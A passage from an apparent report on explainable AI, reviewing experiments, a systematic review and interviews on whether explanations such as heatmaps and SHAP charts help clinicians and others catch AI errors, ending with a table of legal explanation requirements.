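An experiment can show what people contribute only if it also measures how the AI performs without them. The first two rows below come from experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, as described by Vaccaro and colleagues. The third row comes from the student experiment, where the figure for people alone is the accuracy of the students' first choices.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
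|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Predicting which students drop out | 65.5% | 73% | 72.3% |

The AI raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 points, but the middle column shows that the AI alone was more accurate still. People could have reached 69% with no idea when the AI was right, by following it in a random 78% of cases and using their own judgement in the rest. In the bird task, random switching between 81% and 73% could not have produced 90%, so participants must have had some sense of when to follow the AI.

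The same problem affects claims about explanations. Suppose an explanation persuaded everyone to follow the AI on every hotel review. Their accuracy would rise from 69% to 73%, and a researcher who measured only people's accuracy might conclude that the explanation had improved their judgement, even though they were no longer using their own judgement. If the AI were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy to 50%, below the 55% they achieved alone.

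This makes the newest pooled result hard to interpret. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI. Its October 2026 run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002).

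The change since 2024 could mean that explanations from generative AI are more helpful than heatmaps. It could also mean that fluent explanations persuade people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. Consistent with the second possibility, gains over people working alone were larger when the AI outperformed them. But only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most of the data can't be used to tell the two possibilities apart.

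The result also has statistical problems. The researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and they call this part of the analysis exploratory. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that unsuccessful small experiments went unpublished. The automated procedure adds uncertainty because the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI agent also disagreed with 17% of the decisions it checked about which full papers to include, mostly because it couldn't access the text.

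Measuring the AI's performance alone is useful even when the AI shouldn't decide alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that law, ethics or safety may require a person to make the decision, in which case improving on people alone is a sensible goal. A person may also be worth including if she prevents rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy falls slightly. A bank that must keep a loan officer in charge would still benefit from knowing whether she improves on the model or only approves its recommendations.

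To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers also need a group that gets the AI's advice without the explanation. They should assign people to the groups at random and record how often each group follows good advice and how often it follows bad advice. In the hotel example, if an explanation only made people agree with the AI more often, researchers would then see the increase in overreliance, even though average accuracy had risen.

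## Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians have years of diagnostic training, so they may notice more readily than lay people when an explanation makes no sense. The US Food and Drug Administration has relied on this idea. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the agency asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. In 2023, researchers at the university published a randomized experiment that tested whether clinicians catch a faulty model by reviewing its explanations.

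### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants worked online through nine short case descriptions, each about a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The descriptions included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes. Their accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

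According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the first two vignettes had no AI input, the next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six vignettes and from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased for the other three. Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 participants to see a heatmap with each prediction, while the other 231 saw only the prediction.

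One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age from the X-ray and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, participants got 73.0% of the judgements right. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from that baseline.

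| What participants saw | Change in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Each participant made nine judgements across three vignettes, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per participant. According to The Hospitalist, the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed a disease the patient didn't have.

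Heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of this loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect or may have recovered more than half of it. Participants with heatmaps were still clearly below their baseline, so the heatmaps didn't recover the whole loss.

The comparison between participants with and without heatmaps is the most reliable part of the experiment, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. The comparison with the baseline is weaker because the baseline used only two vignettes, which always came first, so practice, tiredness or easier cases could have affected the results.

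### Why the heatmaps did not rescue them

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the bias from the heatmaps and stop relying on the model. They considered the explanations obvious because the biased model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness.

Many participants lacked the background knowledge to do so. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that nearly 67% of them did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. Clinicians who don't know this have little reason to treat a highlighted collarbone as a warning.

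As with the fox pictures in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, the heatmaps showed which areas mattered but not why. To see the error, a participant had to realize that the highlighted bones revealed the patient's age, and that the model was using age instead of signs of pneumonia. Even someone who worked this out might have thought it reasonable, because pneumonia is more common in old people. A sentence stating that the prediction depended almost entirely on the patient's age would have been easier to question, though the experiment didn't test this.

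Some clinicians may not have studied the heatmaps. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) asked doctors to prescribe the next hour's treatment for six mannequins simulating intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI recommended treatments, some of them unsafe. The doctors did not pay more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026).

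Jabbour and colleagues acknowledged that a web survey differs from work on a ward, that their participants were younger than average (the median age was 34), and that other clinicians might understand the heatmaps better. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists, who might be expected to understand heatmaps better because they read images for a living. The radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heatmaps did not make them less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Adding numerical details didn't help either. The researchers in that study had designed the explanations by hand, so a poor explanation method can't be the whole reason for the failure.

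Jabbour and colleagues concluded that clinicians "may not be able to serve as a backstop against flawed AI" (quoted in HealthDay, 2023).

### A small gain for dermatologists

Dermatologists seem to have done better with a different kind of explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in magnified photographs of skin. Each diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them of melanomas, without knowing the proportions.

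In the first phase, participants saw the AI's diagnosis alone. At least two weeks later they saw the same photographs in the same order, now with an explanation. Dermatologists already use certain visual characteristics to recognize melanoma, and the explanation named the one the model was most confident about and outlined where it appeared. The researchers did not tell participants that the photographs were the same.

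Balanced accuracy, the average of the scores on melanomas and on moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). Each photograph counted for 6.25 percentage points, so the average gain was less than half a photograph per dermatologist. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse.

Many of the 34 dermatologists who improved and the 20 who got worse would probably have changed without any explanation, because anyone who diagnoses difficult photographs twice will change some answers. The data therefore don't show which of them the explanations helped or misled. If improving and getting worse were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The test behind the p-value also takes account of how much each person changed, which somewhat strengthens the evidence for an average gain.

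Twenty-five dermatologists took part on site, wearing eye-tracking devices, and the rest took part online. The on-site group's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, which was not significant (p = 0.31). The online group's rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. Because the two gains are similar, the lack of significance on site seems more likely to be due to the small sample than to a failure to repeat the finding.

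### What the order of the phases could explain

Every dermatologist used the AI without explanations before using it with them. By the time they saw the explanations, they had practised the task and become more familiar with the AI, and either could have raised their accuracy. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember medical images poorly, though they admit that the evidence comes from radiology. But practice could help even someone who remembers none of the images. To rule out these effects, the researchers could have shown half the participants the explanations first, or had another group use the AI without explanations twice.

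The gain may also reflect greater willingness to follow the AI. The on-site group made 400 diagnoses in each phase and agreed with the AI on 342 without explanations and 355 with them. Their correct diagnoses increased by about nine. If the AI gave the same diagnoses both times, then with only two possible answers, agreement rose by about 11 cases where the AI was right and two where it was wrong. A general increase in agreement would have produced much the same pattern, because the model's balanced accuracy was 86.5% on the test set that supplied the photographs. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but there is no sign in them that explanations helped this group spot the AI's mistakes.

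Agreeing with the model more often is useful only if the model stays accurate. The model's balanced accuracy was 76.9% on photographs from a clinic whose images the developers had kept out of training. Dermatologists at that clinic might have become less accurate by agreeing with it more often. Ordinary practice also differs from the experiment because most moles are harmless and dermatologists know something about the patient.

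### What the type of explanation could explain

A dermatologist can look at the outlined area and decide whether the named characteristic is there. Jabbour's heatmaps didn't give clinicians anything that specific to check. This may explain why the dermatologists did better, and a 2024 study by Chanda's group offers some support. It found a smaller gain over plain AI, which wasn't statistically significant. Participants in that study saw every characteristic the model detected, including those detected with low confidence, and Chanda and colleagues think the extra information may have confused people. But the 2024 study also used a less accurate model and asked participants to rate their confidence and trust, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the explanation.

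The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. With the standard model, Jabbour's participants did 1.5 points better with heatmaps than without them, while Chanda and colleagues' dermatologists gained 2.8 points from explanations. Both gains are small and came from explaining a model that was usually right, and the 1.5 points could easily be chance. The heatmaps clearly failed with the biased model, but Chanda and colleagues did not test a biased model, so it is still unknown whether naming familiar characteristics would help doctors reject bad advice.

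*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the diagnostic advice in the experiment was correct, so the study can't show whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice.

### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din and colleagues collected 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. For each outcome, they took the studies that had measured it directly and counted how many reported a benefit.

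| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Clinical usefulness, mostly as rated by clinicians | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The third row is weaker evidence that explanations improve decisions than it first appears, because the review included two kinds of comparison for this outcome. Some studies compared clinicians who had an explained AI with clinicians who had an unexplained one, and others compared them with clinicians who had no AI. In the second kind, the AI's prediction could have caused the whole improvement.

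Jin and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours from 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with both. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as one of their positive results. But 5.2 of those 6 points came before the neurosurgeons had seen a heatmap, and the remaining 0.8 was not significant. When the heatmap led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

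Counting positive studies also gives a study of four clinicians the same weight as a study of 40. The median study had ten clinicians, and one had a single clinician. Small studies often miss real effects. When they report a significant effect, they tend to overestimate its size, because only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample.

Ud Din and colleagues tried to allow for this when they rated each study's risk of bias. They first checked each study against five criteria suited to its design. Meeting four or five meant a low risk, three a moderate risk, and fewer a high risk. They then rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk and allowed those with 10 to 19 no better than moderate, whatever their design. They describe these thresholds as somewhat arbitrary. They rated 31 studies as high risk, 13 as moderate and eight as low, which adds up to 52 studies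 instead of 51.

These ratings combine two separate problems. Small samples make results imprecise, whereas bias pushes them in one direction and can be severe even in a large study. A low rating also doesn't mean that a study measured decisions. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians about their opinions of heatmaps. Another, which the review calls the most rigorous, had 118 participants who weren't medical experts, although the review was supposed to cover clinicians.

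The low-risk studies that measured decisions are less encouraging than the table. Besides the study of neurosurgeons, one found that 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI. In another, a trial by Carlile and colleagues (2020), 45 doctors in a working emergency department received an AI's reading of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19 pneumonia, with Grad-CAM heatmaps. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. By contrast, a 2025 study of narrowed neck arteries reported better diagnosis at three centres with an AI that provided explanations.

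Only six studies directly tested what happens when the AI is wrong. In one, ten clinicians followed the AI's predictions 86% of the time, even when the researchers had chosen cases it got wrong. The two studies with positive results deliberately made clinicians compare alternatives. One presented evidence for and against a diagnosis. The other showed similar past cases, which raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

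Ud Din and colleagues conclude from results like these that examples and familiar medical concepts are more promising than heatmaps. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The two safety studies had 10 and 16 clinicians and came from the same research group. The strongest support for counterfactual examples comes from the 118 non-experts, who rated them better than LIME and another attribution method.

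The review's reference list also omits relevant experiments, including Jabbour's study and the two dermatology studies. The review calls the experiment with 92 radiologists the largest of its kind that its search found, and it says the field has no randomized trials, although Jabbour and colleagues had randomized 457 clinicians two years before the search ended. Adding their result would hardly change a count of positive studies, but it is better evidence about biased advice than most of the studies in that count.

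### Validation or explanation

If explanations improve diagnosis so little, clinicians might do better to demand proof that a model works instead. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on whether clinical AI has to be explainable. They found opinion divided, with no trend towards either side.

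The most frequently mentioned sceptic is the ethicist Alex John London, who argues that accuracy should come before explanation. Doctors often don't know why a treatment works and rely on trials showing that it does. Other sceptics give lithium as an example. Trials could justify using a model in the same way. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool. They include whether researchers studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong, but not whether the tool can explain individual predictions.

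Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over to new hospitals more reliably than a model's accuracy does. One model that detects diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting in a Thai hospital made many images unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures call for better training data and open reporting of how developers built and tested the model. They are right that a heatmap wouldn't have fixed the lighting. Still, the example suggests that validation takes more than one successful trial. The melanoma model also lost almost 10 points of accuracy on another clinic's photographs, so a hospital that relies on validation has to test the model on its own patients and keep testing it.

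Blackman and Veerapen also argue that a demand for explainability can only lower the best achievable accuracy, because explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, and the best member of a subset can't beat the best member of the whole set. The logic is sound, but it applies only to rules that restrict which model a hospital may use. A developer can add a heatmap to an existing model without changing its predictions. The argument also concerns the best possible algorithm, which developers may never find, and it doesn't account for clinicians, whose decisions depend on more than the model's accuracy.

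### Finding errors

The most practical argument for explanations is that they expose mistakes. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from patient records. A closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. The model could be accurate in that hospital but fail in hospitals where priests visited at different times. Another model treated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, because patients with asthma had received more intensive care.

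London disputes how much the asthma case proves, arguing that a model with fuller information about treatment would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But someone first had to discover that the information was missing. Explanations help people find such problems, as LIME did with the classifier of posts about religion.

These discoveries came from examining how a model worked in general, whereas Jabbour's participants had a few X-rays, a prediction for each and a diagnosis to make. The error-detection argument is therefore a good reason for a hospital to have specialists inspect a model before clinicians use it, but a much weaker reason to expect a doctor on a ward to find the same fault from one heatmap.

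### Consent

Some argue that patients can't give informed consent to a treatment if nobody can explain the diagnosis behind it. An explanation might also help a patient accept bad news, or at least give her some sense of why she received it. Opponents reply that consent has always required an account of risks and benefits, not of mechanisms.

Blackman and Veerapen support the opponents with two comparisons. Doctors sometimes diagnose an idiopathic illness, one with no known cause, and sometimes reach a diagnosis by excluding the alternatives. Patients consent to treatment in both cases. The second comparison is weaker than it looks, because a doctor who has excluded the alternatives can tell the patient what they were and which tests ruled them out. The patient can then ask for another test. A doctor who has only an opaque model's output can't offer anything similar. In practice she will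 usually have other evidence, and Blackman and Veerapen point out that many arguments for explainability wrongly assume the AI decides alone.

Consent may also require information that no heatmap contains. For example, a patient who cares more about avoiding side effects than about living longer needs to know if a model recommends whichever treatment gives the longest expected survival. Her doctor can learn this from a description of the model's purpose, without an explanation of the individual recommendation.

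### Responsibility

A doctor whose diagnosis differs from an opaque model's can still judge rationally which is more likely to be right, using how often each is correct. Some authors overstate her difficulty when they conclude that clinicians, who have to justify their decisions, need the model's reasons to do so. Suppose she is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no diagnosis, the model is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right in about 69% of cases. She can get that figure from validation, but she can't tell from it whether this patient is one of the other 31%. A good explanation could help her find out if it pointed to something she could check.

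Blackman and Veerapen compare relying on an opaque model to following a clinical guideline, and say that neither has to compromise a clinician's diligence. The comparison holds only if the clinician knows which patients the evidence covers and is free to depart from the advice.

AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, describes clinicians as the "final filter" for AI outputs, often with limited insight into how the AI reached them. If a hospital provides heatmaps to give clinicians that insight and then blames them for missing the model's errors, it is holding them responsible for a task that Jabbour's participants did poorly, even though the researchers had tried to make the errors obvious.

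## Interviews and surveys in hospitals and companies

Jabbour's experiment showed that heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. It didn't show what those clinicians would have wanted to know instead. Interviews and surveys can uncover needs that nobody thought to test, habits such as ignoring long explanations, and obstacles such as a chart axis that a nurse can't understand. They can't show whether an explanation improves care, because that requires comparing people's decisions with and without it.

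Recent clinical interviews also mostly concern tools that aren't yet in use. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) describe one reason in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. A hospital can generally test an AI system in live practice only after it is certified as a medical device, but European developers have to demonstrate transparency to get that certification. Researchers therefore show clinicians prototypes and ask what they would do with them.

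### Two explanations of one alert

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a prototype that predicts, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient's condition will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm. For each of two patients, participants saw the top three factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that set off the alarm first, while the second omitted it. For the other patient, both methods included the vital sign that set off the alarm but ranked it differently.

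The conflict didn't much bother the participants, as long as the prediction was correct. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient in light of everything else they knew. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation was poor, because the staff have to work out what is wrong with the patient anyway.

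This attitude makes sense for someone who treats an explanation as a hint about where to look. However, clinicians on a ward don't know whether an alert is correct when it arrives. Both predictions in the study were correct, so it can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

Rahman and colleagues also judge the explanations by whether they name the vital sign that set off the alarm, but the model may have used a different vital sign to predict it. For example, it might have predicted an alarm for rapid breathing from an earlier fall in blood pressure. An explanation that named breathing would then correctly identify what set off the alarm but misdescribe how the model predicted it. A nurse might not care about the difference, but an engineer looking for a fault in the model would.

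### Trust through agreement

Twelve of the Australian participants associated trust with explanations that matched their own thinking. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar finding from interviews at a Danish online clinic with five of the nine psychologists who screen its patients. A model read questionnaire answers and recommended treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia. The psychologists assessed four fictional patients themselves and then looked at the model's recommendation and the factors for and against it.

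One psychologist trusted the model more after using it because "I agree with it, or it agrees with me", but added that both might be wrong. The developers had trained the model on treatment choices by the clinic's own psychologists, so its agreement with a member of the team may mean only that it reproduces the team's habits, including any regular mistakes. The researchers gave participants no figures on the model's accuracy, and some psychologists said they would want such evidence.

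The explanations did help with the fourth patient, whose questionnaire scores were all low. The model recommended treatment for a specific phobia, mainly because the patient had answered yes to a question about having one. Several psychologists had overlooked that answer but could immediately confirm it in the record. This fits the experimental evidence that explanations are most useful when the reader can check them.

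People who trust a model when it agrees with them may want explanations mainly when it disagrees. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) report this in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, based on interviews with 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina, four of them physicians. Their prototype displayed the risk that treatment would stop controlling a patient's virus, with a LIME explanation. Wu and colleagues quote only one participant on this point, who expected to open the explanation if the model's risk level differed from their own and probably not otherwise. The participant was guessing about future behaviour. Nobody had to resolve a real disagreement with the model, because the risk levels on the screen were illustrations, not its predictions for those patients.

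The habit is still plausible, since participants in the student dropout experiment also spent longer on the AI's advice after a disagreement. It would be especially risky with a model trained on a clinic's own past decisions, because the model could share many of the staff's mistakes.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All considered the same patient, for whom a model had used seven blood values to predict the risk of a sudden worsening of heart failure. They saw a SHAP bar chart, a table with three counterfactuals, and a rule from the Anchors method based on two of the blood values.

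| Explanation | Ranked first by | Average rank | Participants confused by some part of it | Participants who made positive comments about what it conveyed of the prediction's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 12 | 1.26 | 7 | 9 |
| Counterfactual table | 1 | 2.20 | 6 | 8 |
| Two-value rule | 2 | 2.53 | 4 | 4 |

Seven participants had trouble with the SHAP chart, for example because they didn't know what a SHAP value was, though a brief explanation from the interviewers helped. Six misread the counterfactual table as a series of measurements over time. The rule confused the fewest people but was the least popular, because ten participants found it too simple to add much to what they already knew.

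The last column is more worrying because nine participants commented positively on what the SHAP chart conveyed about the prediction's accuracy, though such a chart doesn't show how often the model's predictions are right. They may have judged the prediction by whether the chart looked medically sensible, since ten said that it matched their own experience. But a model can use sensible factors and still be wrong about a patient.

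Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, also found that SHAP was the favourite. Ten specialists at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, considered predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to stay in hospital. They compared a SHAP chart with a small decision tree that a method called AraucanaXAI fitted around each patient, and with a Bayesian network, a model that its developers consider readable without a separate explanation. They rated whether each one was easy to understand and whether it helped them decide.

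SHAP scored highest on both questions, and the Bayesian network scored lowest. The two ratings usually rose and fell together, perhaps because explanations that are easier to understand are more helpful, or because the specialists answered both questions from one general impression. Pairs of specialists who rated the same patients agreed poorly, so a hospital that asks one doctor to choose a format could easily end up with one that colleagues dislike.

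### Time and experience

SHAP charts appealed partly because they were quick to read. Two of the specialists in Pavia, who thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart but more than 30 on each tree. In Germany, seven participants found the counterfactual table slow to read. Half of the Australian participants wanted explanations to be short and optional.

Preferences also differed by job. Infectious disease specialists in Pavia chose SHAP for 72% of their cases. Emergency specialists chose it for 44% and the tree for 36%. One emergency specialist said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors use.

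Eight of the German participants suggested combining formats. For example, the SHAP chart could appear by default, and readers could click to open the counterfactuals when a prediction looked doubtful. This would save time on routine patients, but readers would see the extra detail only if they already had doubts.

The effect of experience on people's need for explanations is less clear. Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff benefit most from explanations and that the need fades as people get used to a tool, but only two of the 14 participants linked the need for explanations to experience. None of the 14 had used an AI-based decision tool at work, and the researchers didn't follow them over time, so the claim that the need fades is a prediction.

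The German interviews point to a different effect of expertise. One cardiologist said that experienced colleagues prefer to see more of the data, while others thought the two-value rule might suit general practitioners or doctors outside their own specialty. Both studies could be right if beginners want the reasoning spelled out and specialists want the data so they can reason for themselves. In Pavia, specialists with more years of experience tended to agree with the model more often. This seems to conflict with the idea that experience makes people rely on their own judgement, but ten people are too few to settle the question.

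### Requests for more information about the patient

Many requests for better explanations were requests for more facts about the patient. All five Danish psychologists considered it a serious limitation that the model ignored what patients had written in their own words. One said that the scores can indicate a clear case of depression while the text shows that the clinic should reject the application. Nine of the Australian participants wanted information such as medical history and other illnesses. The HIV staff wanted to know about patients' housing, insurance and family support, because a patient with nowhere to receive medicine may stop taking it.

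A better explanation method can't meet these requests, because it can only describe how the model used the inputs it had. A new fact about the patient, by contrast, could improve the decisions of even the ideal reasoner that Guo and colleagues describe. When clinicians call an explanation incomplete, developers should therefore ask them whether they want to know more about the model or the patient.

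Some of the missing information was simple. The HIV prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and one participant couldn't tell when someone had recorded a patient's drug use. In Germany, participants wanted to see the normal range for each blood value. These problems are easy to fix, but computing a faithfulness score would not have revealed them.

Clinicians also wanted to know how certain the model was. The Danish prototype showed each probability as a shape that widened as the model became less certain. The psychologists often mixed up the terms "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they understood the shapes and considered them one of the most useful parts of the display.

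### Explanations as advice about treatment

Clinicians want to know what to do about a risk, and this can lead them to read too much into an explanation. One member of the HIV staff imagined a patient with a 67% risk of treatment failure, of which 20% came from drug abuse and 15% from homelessness, and said they would then ask a social worker about housing. Finding the patient a home may help, but the 15% doesn't show by how much. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions from methods such as SHAP may not even show whether changing a feature would raise or lower the model's own estimate. Determining the effect on the patient's health would also require medical evidence.

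Counterfactuals carry a similar risk. In the German table, raising the patient's haemoglobin lowered the predicted risk. One cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a blood transfusion, which would be the wrong treatment. The cardiologist also objected that a sodium level in the table was incompatible with life. Other participants liked the table because it seemed to suggest treatments. Both the transfusion warning and this enthusiasm arose because a description of the model looks like advice about the patient.

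### What clinicians liked and what they did

The study in Pavia allows a rough comparison between preferences and decisions. Each specialist considered ten patients. The model was right about the first five and wrong about the other five, and the specialists knew that some of its predictions were wrong. On average they still agreed with 86% of the ten predictions, so they must have agreed with at least 72% of the wrong ones, even if they agreed with every correct one. The two who thought aloud each agreed with nine of the ten, and so with at least four of the five wrong ones.

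The explanations didn't necessarily cause this agreement. Bergomi and colleagues had no group without explanations, and they didn't ask the specialists for their own judgement before showing them the model's prediction. They also counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic. The think-aloud sessions suggested that many of these cases were borderline, so agreeing with the model wasn't always a medical mistake. Still, the specialists often rated the explanations as helpful but rarely rejected the predictions that conflicted with the hospital's decisions.

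There are several reasons a popular explanation might not improve decisions. A tidy bar chart is as easy to read when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. A list of expected factors is reassuring. People rating an explanation also can't take account of errors they haven't noticed. Such errors were even harder to notice in the German and Australian studies, because the German participants saw a single patient and the Australian ones saw only correct predictions.

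Clinicians may also like an explanation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Some German participants would use the SHAP chart to discuss a prognosis with a patient or a colleague. A hospital might reasonably want the chart for this purpose even if diagnoses stayed the same, but it shouldn't treat the chart's popularity as evidence of safety. It could use interviews to discard the formats that staff misread, then test the rest on cases where the model is wrong.

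### Explanations inside organisations

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), the first broad study of how organisations used explanations, found that explanations seldom reached the people affected by a model's decisions. The study drew on interviews with about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to find faults in a model before release. Of the eight deployments listed in the paper, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators.

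Organisations had practical reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and realistic counterfactuals were hard to generate. Explanations could also leak private information from the training data. Most importantly, explanations often clashed with what domain experts believed, partly because models had picked up correlations with no causal basis.

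Engineers treated a strange explanation as a sign that something might be wrong with the model. But some organisations had experts vet explanations before users saw them, and many considered a close match with expert intuition essential to success. These practices conflict, because an expert who rejects every strange explanation will also reject the ones that reveal a fault, such as the LIME output that exposed the flawed classifier of posts about religion. Users would then see only plausible explanations and might conclude that the model reasons as an expert does.

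Bhatt and colleagues described the situation in 2019, and most of the organisations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, which promotes good practice, so ordinary companies may have done less. Haas and colleagues cite later evidence from healthcare, a survey of 40 computing and healthcare professionals. Only 27.5% received explanations of the decisions and recommendations of AI systems in routine use, which suggests that the gap persisted, at least in that small sample.

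Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. According to the abstract, only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had received.

That figure is very rough. The body of the paper identifies only three participants who explicitly wanted explanations of how the AI worked, and four who didn't care or didn't need to know. When the interviewers asked about times when more knowledge would have helped, about six people answered with a firm yes. One of these six was also among the four who didn't need to know how the AI worked, and another is listed as participant 19, although the study had only 18 participants. The safest conclusion is that demand for explanations varied widely, even among experienced professionals.

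Participants were often more interested in a system's limits than in its inner workings. They wanted to see unusual cases where it might fail. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that people need to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. At least 11 of the 18 participants wanted to know about the data, for instance whether the training data resembled the situation they would use the system in. Documentation and test results could answer many of these questions without explaining any single output.

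Many participants preferred to investigate for themselves. One analyst changed the inputs to see how the output changed, and sometimes repeated the analysis without the tool to compare the answers. This resembles the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it has the same limits.

Others asked the people who had built the system. The same analyst described sitting next to a developer and asking "a lot of dumb questions", which worked better than going through the sales staff. Unlike a printed chart, a conversation can adapt to what the listener has misunderstood. It can also prepare someone to explain the system to others, which several participants had to do. The analyst, for example, had to present results to commanders and disliked using a tool they couldn't explain. Most patients and loan applicants will never meet the developers of the model that assessed them, so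 they depend on what the hospital or bank chooses, or is obliged, to tell them.

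## What laws require an explanation to say

A US bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant its main reasons. EU law gives similar rights to people affected by several kinds of automated decision, and US law on medical software concerns what clinicians can review. The laws differ in who receives the explanation and whether it must be faithful, understandable or useful.

| Law | Recipient | Required content | Qualities demanded |
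|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Faithfulness; understanding only in part |
| EU data protection law | Person affected by a fully automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to her data | Faithfulness, understanding, and enough usefulness to contest the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Organisation using a high-risk system | Instructions and information for interpreting outputs | Understanding and usefulness; the instructions must also be correct |
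| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Understanding; faithfulness by implication |
| US exemption for medical software | Clinician | The basis for each recommendation | Understanding, and enough usefulness for an independent judgement |

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

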